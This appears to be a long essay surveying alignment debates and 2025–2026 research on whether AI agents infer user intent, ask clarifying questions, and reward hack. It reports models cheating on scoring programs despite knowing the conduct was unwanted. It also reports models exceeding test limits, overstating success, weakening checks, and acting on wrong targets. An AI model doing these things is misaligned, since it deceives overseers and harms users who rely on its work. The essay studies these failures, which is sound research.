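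Even then people might not be safe, since the true morality might not favour them. Müller and Cannon grant that there are arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome, though they don't endorse the idea. Bostrom had similarly suggested in *Superintelligence* that, if pleasure is all that matters, a moral machine might turn everything within reach, including human brains, into whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. He proposed letting it convert almost all of the accessible universe but keeping the Milky Way for us.

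Häggström also describes a possibility between the two extremes, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. An AI that revises its goals could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis describes such machines, and would always settle on the one true morality if the tall order holds. In the intermediate case, it could settle on only a limited number of goals, some good for people and some terrible. Designers would then have less freedom to choose an AI's goal than Bostrom's graph suggests, but they would not have to specify the right goal exactly. They would have to start the AI close enough to a good stable goal for its own reflection to lead it there.

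## 2020–2026: language models learn what people mean

Nearly all the machines in this dispute received their goals before they knew much about people. Engineers train large language models in the opposite order, first to predict human writing and then to do what people ask.

Predicting text well takes some knowledge of what people mean. Suppose a guest in a story says it is getting late, and her husband fetches their coats. To predict that he will fetch them, a network must have learned, in some form, that her remark was a hint. People often write about what others want, hint at and misunderstand, so a large body of training text contains many examples to learn from.

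That doesn't yet make the network useful to someone who wants help. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a pure text predictor. When someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced more requests like that one, such as to explain gravity to a six-year-old. This was a reasonable prediction, because such a line might well come from a list of exercises. GPT-3 may have been able to predict what a person asking this would want, but it was trained to continue the text.

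OpenAI changed this in 2022 with InstructGPT, and later chatbots still use much of its training method. Workers wrote good answers to sample requests, and engineers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Workers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. Engineers trained a second network to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward for further training. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model can hardly have contained more knowledge about people, but its training had taught it to use the knowledge it had.

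A modest number of rankings can achieve this because the model already has the concepts they pick out. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, a 2023 essay by the alignment researcher Seth Herd, describes the rankings as pointing to areas of meaning the model has learned from text. Workers who mark down a few condescending answers don't have to list every way of being condescending. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, by contrast, had no concepts, so it needed a verdict on every possible future. Still, the rankings reward what the workers like, which may not be what a user meant.

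### Hints and implied meanings

*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) tested whether five models grasp what a speaker implies by comparing their interpretations with those of human readers. For remarks that hinted at a feeling, GPT-4's interpretations matched the spread of human ones with an R² of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. Smaller models did worse. All five models are old by 2026 standards, and the researchers wrote the remarks themselves.

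*From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025) used a language that makes up little of the text on which models train. On a test of implied meaning in Slovene, people scored 0.85 on average. GPT-5 scored 0.81 with instructions in Slovene and 0.83 with instructions in English, while the weakest model scored 0.43 and 0.51. Models fell furthest behind people on the category called Quantity, after Grice's expectation that speakers say as much as the hearer needs and no more. (If a host says that some of the guests have left, for example, hearers infer that others are still there.)

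In these tests, the model has to say what a given remark means. A model working as an assistant also has to notice, without being asked, that a request involves more than its literal meaning. *AURA* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks where Lin Wei is and may want to know whether she is free to talk. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a person at a medical appointment asks for Do Not Disturb on their phone but may still want calls from emergency contacts to get through.

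### When the user doesn't know either

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that timed-out payments have usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does as the owner says will charge customers twice. The owner hasn't read the logs, so asking him would not help much.

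Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks of this kind. Each has five requirements, of which the opening request covers at most two. An agent can discover all five from the project's files or by running experiments. The researchers told the agents to treat the request as evidence of what the task needed, to investigate, and to ask when necessary. GPT-5.6-Sol met all five requirements in 64.1 percent of tasks when they were spelled out, but in 10.9 percent on its first attempt with only the owner's request. MiMo-v2.6-Pro had the best first-attempt result with only the request, 28.1 percent, compared with 81.3 percent with the full list. The eight frontier models in the study scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower on their first attempt with only the request than with the full list.

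Those figures count only the tasks in which a model met every requirement. When the requirements are counted individually, GPT-5.6-Sol met 88.8 percent of them with the full list and 48.8 percent without it. Liu and colleagues also tested each model with instructions to implement the request as written and infer nothing. The frontier models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when they were free to infer, so they do infer a good deal, though not enough to meet every requirement.

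Any of these models could presumably say that the shop owner doesn't want his customers to pay twice. They didn't foresee that a retry would charge customers again, so this seems to be a failure of foresight, like the household agent's with the fall alarm, rather than a failure to understand the owner. The evidence was sometimes easy to find. The researchers examined 100 failed runs, including some by much weaker models. In 21 of them, the agent's own test had printed the violation and the agent never fixed it. In 25, the agent made up a rule where the project's documentation gave a different one.

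Gaps like these are common in real work. In 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56 percent of the opening requests left out something the task turned out to need. An agent could have inferred about half of the useful requirements that users added later.

### Knowing when to ask

Other facts are known only to a particular person. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 software and database tasks and removed three to five necessary facts from each. One task asks for the number of quick pit stops in motor races without defining "quick". They kept only gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or by a lucky guess. The agent could question a simulated colleague, which supplied a missing fact if the question was about that fact and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

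Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 percent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the facts, and 39.3 percent when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 86.0 to 17.3 percent on the database tasks and from 67.3 to 1.3 percent on the software tasks.

The agents asked more often than the drop suggests, because a task fails if even one gap is left unfilled. Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61 percent of the missing facts in the database tasks. An agent that uncovered each of four facts independently with that probability would get all four in about 14 percent of its attempts (0.61⁴) and would succeed at least once in three attempts about 36 percent of the time, which is close to the actual result. GPT-5.4 uncovered 27 percent of the facts in the software tasks, and the same calculation gives it a success rate below 2 percent.

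Models found many of the gaps only after they had started work. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the task description but not the database, the share of missing facts it uncovered fell from 61 to 11 percent. The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for well-aimed questions. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks, including kinds of tasks it had not trained on. This suggests that training can at least partly correct poor questioning without first making a model much more intelligent.

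In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to measure separately whether models notice an ambiguity and whether they act on it. They gave ten older models 1,000 questions, of which 575 had more than one reasonable reading, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each of three film versions. When they asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most models correctly said yes 60 to 80 percent of the time. When they just asked the questions, no model requested clarification more than about 5 percent of the time.

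The models seem to have had knowledge they did not use, but the gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct answers came from a tendency to say yes. The second prompt also included an instruction to answer, so models that answered were following it.

A wrong guess about what a request means matters more when an agent can delete things. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as removing an old branch of a software project. They varied how clearly the request described the job but kept the right action the same. In the runs where an agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9 percent of the time when the request named its target exactly, but only 8.6 percent of the time when the request said something like "the old one"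 and several things fitted. Across the whole test, agents hit the wrong target or did too much in 27 to 46 percent of all runs, and in more than half of the runs where they acted.

The agents mostly used small or inexpensive models, and Ji and colleagues had switched off the prompts that normally ask a person for permission. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in about 40 percent of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in less than 2 percent. The surrounding software also affected the rate, with one model asking in 31.8 percent of runs in its maker's own program and 10.5 percent in another.

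Agents were barely less likely to act when a mistake could do more damage. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when the job affected a contained test system and in 64.0 percent when it affected a shared or live one. A careful employee would hesitate more over the live system. Ji and colleagues explain that an unclear target gives the agent a definite question to ask, while danger alone does not. That may be so, but an agent can always ask the user to confirm a dangerous job.

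Earlier studies summarised in *AgentAbstain* (2026) found the same tendency. In one, agents that lacked a detail they needed to operate a software tool tended to make it up. People also guess. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) looked at recorded conversations in which one person tells another what to build with blocks. The builders rarely asked about ambiguous wording and usually went ahead, which is often sensible when a mistake means only a few misplaced blocks. Language models given the same conversations sometimes did ask.

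### What happens when agents are told to ask

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told agents to question the client before starting work. They based 100 tasks on real freelance jobs from Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses, then builds the software without further help. In a separate run that starts from the same conversation, the agent takes a quiz on what the client wants.

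GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5 percent on the quiz, and its software passed every test in 67 of the 100 tasks. GPT-6 Astra had helped to write the quiz and the reference answers, which may have favoured it, but Claude Opus 5 came close with 84.0 percent and 63 tasks. Of the requirements that the client had fully explained, each model got only between 2.8 and 6.4 percent wrong on the quiz.

Li and colleagues also ran two of the smaller models under other conditions. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 6 tasks when it could not talk to the client, 49 after asking questions, and 75 when it received the complete requirements in writing. Asking questions closed most of the gap, and unasked questions and misunderstood answers account for many of the remaining failures. Even with the complete requirements, a quarter of the tasks were too hard for it to build.

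The three benchmarks hide information in different places.

| Study | Where the missing information was | Agent | Success with everything stated | Success when the agent had to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | In the project's files and behaviour | GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% |
| Trinh and colleagues, database tasks | With a simulated colleague | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% |
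| Li and colleagues | With a simulated client whom the agent had orders to question | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 49.0% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the tasks and models differ and the middle row counts the best of three attempts. The first row mainly measures agents' failure to infer what people meant, and the second their failure to ask. But in both cases, agents had little trouble with what people had told them.

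In everyday use, agents ask for clarification more often as the work gets harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35 percent of its stops and clarified a vague or incomplete request in 13 percent. Anthropic trains its models to ask, and admits that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. The data can't show how often it should have asked but didn't.

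### Barnett's argument

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, should make Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger, all at the institute MIRI, more hopeful. His argument was about *value specification*, the problem of producing an explicit, usable criterion that ranks outcomes as people would. He said explicitly that MIRI had not expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about anyone.

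A system can understand people without solving that problem for its makers, since it might lie about what it knows or not reveal it. Programmers can consult an explicit criterion about any outcome and, in principle, connect it to a planner. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to supplying such a criterion. If someone described an outcome and asked whether it was good, GPT-4 usually answered about as sensibly as an average person would, and in plain words.

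He cited a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence that MIRI had thought this would be difficult. Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. He imagined the broom running a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and picks the action with the highest expected score. If the broom is 99 percent sure that the cauldron is full, another bucket might make it 99.1 percent sure. The score doesn't fall when the floor gets wet, so the broom fetches another bucket. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. He first faulted the score for leaving out other things Mickey cared about.

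Barnett regarded the flooding of Mickey's workshop as a failure of specification. He thought GPT-4 would avoid this failure, since it would answer no if asked whether Mickey wanted the workshop flooded. He predicted that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at similar tasks.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports him on cauldrons. The shop's checkout is a harder case. If someone describes a double charge to a language model, the model will call it wrong, but the agent writing the retry module must first predict that the double charge will happen. A criterion can be applied only to outcomes that a person or some part of the system has raised.

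### Prediction, preference and a telephone call

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said MIRI had always been talking about getting something into an AI's preferences, which is different from getting it into its predictions. The complexity of human wishes mattered because a complicated preference is harder to instil correctly than a simple one. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but could not be built just by improving them.

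Barnett answered that this was a reply to something he hadn't said. The comparison also assumes a lot, since physicists have good reasons to think perpetual motion is impossible, but nobody has shown that giving an AI decent preferences is impossible. But Yudkowsky was right that having a criterion does not make a system follow it, as the insurance agent showed.

Someone following the exchange suggested that Barnett's point was about the length of the wish. Yudkowsky had written that no safe wish is smaller than a whole human morality, but with GPT-4 available, a programmer could write a short wish that told the planner to ask GPT-4 what was good. A defender of MIRI replied that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers is just as short. Nobody thinks that instruction would solve the problem, even if the person who answered happened to be a moral philosopher.

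Others objected that the comparison was unfair. A stranger on the telephone knows nothing about the situation, takes a long time to brief, and is much less clever than the superintelligence. A language model that forms part of the system could draw on everything the system knows and assess each step as it came up. This answers the practical objections but leaves the worry that a planner searching widely enough will find plans that the judge gets wrong. If one plan in a thousand is a bad one that the judge wrongly approves, a planner that considers ten plans will probably find none of these, but one that considers ten thousand will find about ten and may rate one of them above every good plan. A judge that agrees with people on ordinary cases is therefore not necessarily safe to optimise against.

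Soares made a similar objection. He wrote that the hard part of specifying values is finding concepts that remain good when something very powerful optimises for them, rather than knowing that you should call for help when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He did not think ordinary people could find such concepts either, at least directly. Barnett found this standard strange, since Yudkowsky's essay on wishes had called only for the judgements a person would make.

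According to another participant, the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people say when asked, and MIRI meant what people would conclude after much more thought. GPT-4 can supply the first, but it is not obvious that it can supply the second. Soares thought the best approach was probably to direct an AI towards those conclusions without trying to describe them. He warned against relying on a language model's idea of that thinking instead of on careful people, because small errors in it could grow into large ones.

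Barnett replied that MIRI had recommended starting with AI for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, and had thought even those tasks would be difficult to specify. The first meaning covers much of what specifying such tasks requires. Language models therefore seem to have made real progress on a problem that MIRI had counted as one of its obstacles. But it was never the main obstacle for Soares, who estimated that choosing what to aim at was less than a fifth of the whole difficulty.

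Better understanding also may not make the right preference more likely to emerge from training. Suppose training favours goals that are simple to express in terms of what the system already knows, and each extra bit of description halves a goal's chances. If "do what people want" takes 12 bits and "do what people will approve of" takes 9, the wrong goal is eight times (2³) as likely. A better world model might shorten the descriptions to 7 and 4 bits, but the wrong goal would still be eight times as likely. These numbers are invented, and greater knowledge might shorten one description more than the other. But under this assumption about training, making the right goal easier to express does not make it more likely to emerge if its rivals benefit equally.

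### What would it take to care?

Some readers questioned the distinction between predicting people's preferences and caring about them. One had often heard that current methods don't really get an AI to care about anything, and asked how anybody could tell. He argued that if developers can steer what a model does, that is evidence about its motives, and that saying it "only predicts" people's preferences is a strong claim about its internal workings that nobody had established.

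He received two different answers. One was that a complete emulation of a human brain would certainly care about things, but that language models work so differently that there is little reason to think they want anything. This leaves open most cases between a brain emulation and a language model. The researcher Vojta Kovařík instead conceded that current models do care about our preferences, but he thought the question had always been whether powerful AI would care *robustly*. It would have to care about nothing else that conflicted with those preferences, apply them correctly in new situations, and keep to them under much stronger optimisation. He said he would change his mind if, for instance, developers could build models that nobody could trick into misbehaving, without adding separate filters.

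Kovařík's answer is more useful because people can test it. Such tests have since found models that took actions they knew were unwanted.

### Mitchell's fallacy and the order of events

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the older objection in a public debate on AI risk in 2023. Her opponents gave the example of an AI that is asked to fix climate change and decides to get rid of the people who emit the carbon. She called this the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence", a phrase that seems to go back to Loosemore. She said it was a mistake to imagine a machine that was smarter than people in every respect but had no common-sense idea of why they had made the request.

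Herd thought she was partly right. Like Bensinger, he saw no contradiction in the example, but he argued that whether understanding helps depends on when it arrives. Bensinger's point about timing holds if an AI might become superintelligent suddenly and without warning, because its makers would have to set its goals beforehand. But neural networks have so far improved at a fairly predictable pace, so Herd concluded that developers can probably stop partway, when a system understands people reasonably well but isn't yet dangerous, and use that understanding to set its goals.

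He described two ways to do this besides training on rankings, which he didn't find promising by itself. One is to build an agent around a language model and write its main goals in ordinary English, which the model interprets using everything it has learned. The other, proposed by the researcher Steve Byrnes, is for AI that learns by reinforcement. Developers would get the half-trained system to think about a concept such as human flourishing, record which parts of the network became active, and connect these to the part that assigns value. The system should then value whatever it understands by flourishing.

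This is a good reply to anyone who still relies on the order of events in the old stories. But Herd acknowledged that both plans needed more work and would give a system only a rough initial match with human values, which further learning or self-modification might undo. He also expected progress to become less predictable once systems began to direct their own learning. Byrnes's plan also depends on the recorded activity representing flourishing itself rather than, say, what people write about it.

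### Ants and anteaters

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly even if it understood its instructions and wanted to follow them. He is concerned that it would have options no human has ever imagined, and that human concepts would fit those options badly. He mostly sets aside the danger that it would take people too literally.

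Nobody can give an example of an option that people can't imagine, so Conitzer supposes that ants had managed to align humans with the interests of ants. In the first of several imaginary human memoirs, people build bridges for ant colonies and spear anteaters, as the ants would want. But when the ants begin to die of a disease, the people have no idea what to do, because no ant could have told them to study medicine. In the second, people may act more freely and get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They set up enormous anteater farms to supply themselves with victims, which the ants could not have forbidden because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

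The obvious precautions also cause problems. If people may only give the ants information, they can tell them where food is but can't explain an infection. If people may only take actions that ants would recognise, they can steer a sick ant away from the colony but can't give it an antifungal drug. In another memoir, people treat the ant hill as sacred and may do anything that leaves it unchanged. To protect the ants, which will never leave Earth, they fill Mars with laboratories and expand across the galaxy.

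In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what people understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, though its members disagree. The Council's approach resembles the further reflection that Soares hoped to rely on. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question always has an answer, because an ant that could understand relativity would no longer be much like an ant.

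For Barnett's proposal, this means a model with excellent human judgement might be unable to usefully evaluate some of the outcomes that matter most, because better knowledge of what people mean can't settle cases that people's intentions don't cover.

Conitzer's argument depends on the gap between AI and people being as wide as the one between people and ants. He suspects that many researchers have a more modest AI in mind, one whose plans people could still follow with enough time and help, and he thinks work on such systems is worthwhile. He is less sure that people can understand everything important, and points out that quantum physics still defies intuition after a century. Unlike ants, people can ask for an explanation and refuse permission until they get one they can follow. That would protect them from some bad plans, but they would also miss out on any good ones that nobody could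 explain to them.

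## 2025–2026: models that know an action is unwanted and take it

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way along the track, yet on average it scored 20 percent more than human players. As DeepMind (2020) later explained, the points had changed the best strategy, so an agent that learned the game well would circle the lagoon.

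This agent had learned only from the game, so it could not have known what a boat was, why people race them, or that anyone would object. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and conduct of AI models, contrasted it with newer models in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). METR reported that the newer models can explain which behaviour their developers don't want and claim they would never cheat, yet some of them cheat anyway.

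OpenAI suggested in 2016 that an agent trained on many similar games might learn the "common sense" idea that the point of a race is to finish it. Language models now have a good deal of this kind of common sense, so their behaviour shows how much it helps.

### Ten answers of "no"

Most of METR's examples came from o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. METR gave it software and AI research tasks that a program scores. One task required a fast program, and o3 submitted one that found the answer the scoring program had already computed.

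On HCAST, one of METR's two sets of tasks, o3 did something of this kind in 0.7 percent of runs. On the other, RE-Bench, it did so in roughly 30 percent of runs, more than 43 times as often, and on one RE-Bench task it eventually did so in every run. METR thinks this may be because RE-Bench lets a model read the whole scoring program, which makes the program easier to get round and may also suggest the idea. Another possible reason is that the RE-Bench tasks are harder.

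METR then asked o3 whether its plans or actions matched the user's intention. For one plan, o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that it had done what the user wanted. In other runs, the agent wrongly assumed it had been given the answers to a programming contest and tried to read them. METR counted these runs as reward hacking but acknowledged that looking for answers that aren't there may not be cheating. Its totals therefore include some cases where the model may just have misunderstood the task.

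The plan that o3 disowned ten times is harder to explain that way. Nor did plainer instructions make much difference. On one research task, METR added various sentences to the request and ran o3 twenty times with each. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, reproduces the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of runs:

| Added to the request | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack, out of 20 |
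|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 19 |
| Please do not cheat | 16 |
| Please do not reward hack | 14 |
| Researchers will use this against Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

Each row covers only twenty runs, so a difference of two or three could easily be chance. METR pays its human testers for good scores, so they also have a reason to cheat, but METR knew of only one who had done anything comparable. People do have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally catches them doing this.

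o3 gained nothing from a high score, because METR's tests don't feed into its training. METR takes the cheating to be a habit that o3 learned when high scores did bring reward, and it is a different thing from tampering with the reward signal itself.

On the task with ten answers of "no", o3 resembles Bensinger's genie, which understands the wish and does something else. But the genie and the insurance agent each always pursued one fixed goal, whereas o3, as far as METR could tell, worked honestly in more than 99 percent of its HCAST runs. The score strongly influences o3's actions in some situations and has very little influence in others.

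### Knowing afterwards and knowing at the time

When METR asked o3 about its plan, it gave the model a new task, to read a plan and judge whether a user would approve of it. The ten answers show that o3 had the knowledge to do this, but not that the knowledge played any part when o3 made the plan. Similarly, writers often spot mistakes on rereading that they missed while typing.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence. METR built an automatic detector for reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, including the private reasoning that METR couldn't normally see. METR read the cases the detector rated highest and found that o3 had reasoned about the shortcut in much the same terms as in its visible answer. Rogero quotes reasoning from training in which OpenAI models called their plans a "fudge" or a "hack" before going ahead.

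This shows that the models chose the shortcuts deliberately. It is weaker evidence that they thought the shortcuts were wrong, since programmers also use "hack" for any quick, clever fix. Kunvar Thaman, whose benchmark Rogero summarises, found an explicit rationale in 72 percent of reward hacking episodes, and took this as a sign that models often regard an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

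The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skill by asking a model to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters, within set limits on what it may do. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it examined went outside the limits some of the time. When AISI asked the models about this afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed, and AISI thinks they may really have misunderstood.

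The models' written reasoning also often didn't show whether they knew an action was unwanted. Many wrote nothing about the forbidden step before taking it, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, chooses when to write out any reasoning. But AISI also found cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

### Shortcuts that agents could have ignored

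In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in data and read what agents wrote about the shortcuts. In each of three tasks, an agent gets a table of numbers and has to write a program that predicts one column from the others. It can score the program on a public test as often as it likes. The researchers later score the same program on a hidden test, where the shortcut doesn't work.

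In the first task, several rows come from the same source. Suppose each row is an electricity bill, and every household in the public test also has four bills in the training data. In the benchmark, 40 percent of the variation follows from the information in the table, 40 percent is specific to the household, and 20 percent is random. A program that uses only the information in the table leaves 60 percent unexplained. One that averages the household's other four bills leaves only about 25 percent, made up of the randomness in the new bill (20) and in the average of the other four (20 ÷ 4 = 5). The second program does much better on the public test, but the hidden test contains only new households, which have no earlier bills.

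In the second task, the public test contains near copies of rows in the training data. In the third, the column to predict is made up of coin flips. No program can get more than half of them right on average without cheating, so a good agent should report that there is nothing to find.

Each of the seven agents had about 180 runs. Two language models judged whether the final program in each run was a case of reward hacking, and 57.1 percent of their judgements were "yes". Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1 percent, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8 percent, though Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. The rate was 82.5 percent on the task with shared sources and 16.3 percent on the coin flips.

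These figures don't measure how often agents knowingly did something unwanted. In half the runs, agents were told to get the best score and not to use the test answers directly, but the instructions didn't mention shared sources or near copies. An electricity company that wanted predictions about its existing customers would be glad to have a program that used their past bills. The judges were also told to count a program as reward hacking if its public score didn't carry over to the hidden test, even when ordinary attempts to improve the program had caused this.

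In the other, more informative half of the runs, the instructions listed duplication and shared sources among the things to avoid. If an agent suspected that an improvement depended on one of these, it was supposed to treat the improvement as invalid, drop it and report the problem. The rate of reward hacking fell from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while most of the other models changed little.

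### What counted as awareness

Both judges found reward hacking in 681 runs. Prasad and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort what the agents had written in those runs into categories.

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Described the shortcut and presented it as a successful method | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
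| Only made general remarks about whether the result would hold on new data | 225 | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness | 46 | 6.8% |
| Wrote nothing usable | 6 | 0.9% |

Prasad and colleagues add the first three rows and report at least some awareness in 92.4 percent of the runs. Their use of "awareness" is generous. An agent that writes that averaging each household's bills worked best knows how it got its score, but it may believe this is what the user asked for. General remarks about new data are routine in this kind of work. Only the second row, about one run in six, shows an agent doubting the method it went on to submit. The true figure could be higher, since an agent may not write down everything it notices.

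Agents also differed widely in what they wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the method in 34.7 percent of its reward hacking runs, compared with 1.1 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In 77.9 percent of its reward hacking runs, DeepSeek described the shortcut and presented it as a success. It may not have recognized a problem, or it may just have been less inclined to mention one.

Prasad and colleagues matched runs with and without the rule against shortcuts. They found 238 pairs in which an agent used the shortcut both times and they could compare what it wrote. Agents questioned the method in 9.7 percent of these runs without the rule and in 26.5 percent, or about 63 runs, with it. In those 63, the agent had been told to discard such results and wrote that its own was doubtful. It understood the problem while it could still discard the result, but submitted it anyway.

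Even so, these agents obeyed the part of the rule that told them to report any problem. A user who read the report would know not to trust the score. The sorting also depends on a single language model, which was one of the seven agents tested and contradicted itself in 28 of its 675 classifications.

Making agents think about validity more often didn't help either. In a further test, four of the agents had to label each experiment valid, invalid or unsure as they recorded it, and were told never to keep one they had labeled invalid. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the judge found reward hacking in 35 of 63 without the labels and 40 of 71 with them, about 56 percent in each case.

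### A game or a job?

METR suggested that a model might see its tasks as a kind of game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. The model could then sincerely say that it would never cheat a user and still look for loopholes in what it took to be a puzzle. That failure would fall under the first of the three questions, not the third, because the model would have misunderstood what the person wanted.

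This is most plausible for hacking tests, where the assignment is to break into things, but it is also plausible for some software benchmarks. Rogero reports that the company Cursor examined runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of software problems and found that in 63 percent of its successes the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A working programmer who found an existing fix would usually be right to use it. Here it was cheating only because the problems were a test of problem-solving, and a model may not give that fact as much weight as its examiners do.

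METR included a sentence about Alzheimer's disease to try to rule out the possibility that o3 saw the task as a game, and o3 still planned to reward hack in 14 of 20 runs. But METR concedes that the example was contrived and that o3 could probably tell. Records of real work avoid this problem because the users want working software. According to Rogero, the research group Transluce looked at real coding sessions and found agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, with severe cases in nearly 2 percent of sessions. However, an agent that overstates its success may sometimes just be mistaken.

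A model that does take everything for a game can still do harm. A set-up mistake made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve, and during that test a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, setting off a security alert. Rogero also reports that OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests. If those models thought they were still in an exercise, they were seriously wrong about where their actions would have effects.

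### When models cheat more

A more capable model might cheat more because it can find more shortcuts, or less because it understands better what people want. Rogero found studies with both results. In Cursor's study, more capable models cheated more, except among GPT models. They also cheated more on the benchmark ImpossibleBench, except among Claude models, but cheated less on another benchmark, SpecBench. AISI saw no clear trend in its own tests and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. So capability alone doesn't seem to prevent or cause cheating.

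Difficulty has a more consistent effect. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), language models played text versions of games such as Wordle and Battleship on a simulated computer. The researchers planted shortcuts in the computer's files, including the puzzle's solution and a bug in the game's code, so software could detect every use of one without a judge having to guess at the model's motives.

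Across twelve models, the average rate of shortcut use was 17.2 percent, ranging from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In most cases, models used the shortcuts more often as the puzzles got harder, which suggests that many of them fall back on cheating when honest play stops working. A model's rate for one kind of shortcut did not predict its rate for another. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the hidden solution but used the planted bug 28 percent of the time.

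The automatic detection can overcount hacking because it flags any agent that opens the solution file, including one that opens it while looking around and then plays fairly. Roth and colleagues also report that hacking is "addictive". When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones, a model that had used the shortcut once almost always used it again. A simpler explanation is that a model that has found the solution file knows where to look next time.

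They also tried telling models that they would be replaced if they lost. This made little difference to how often the models cheated, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated slightly less. If models cheated because they badly wanted to win or survive, the threat would probably have made them cheat more.

### Whether training rewards it

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for the causes in a wider range of tasks. Their eight settings include a sales agent that can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, and a customer service agent that can avoid bad ratings by not sending the feedback link to angry customers. In another setting, the model has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and can pass an automatic check by inventing a summary. Every leading model they tested, most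 of them from 2025, took the unintended option at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often.

To see the effect of training, they compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first with further training that included reinforcement learning, largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The second model cheated more often in every pair, with increases of 32 to 170 percent. (An increase of 170 percent would raise a cheating rate of 10 percent to 27 percent.) On average, the cheating rate roughly quadrupled in coding settings and rose by 43 percent in the others.

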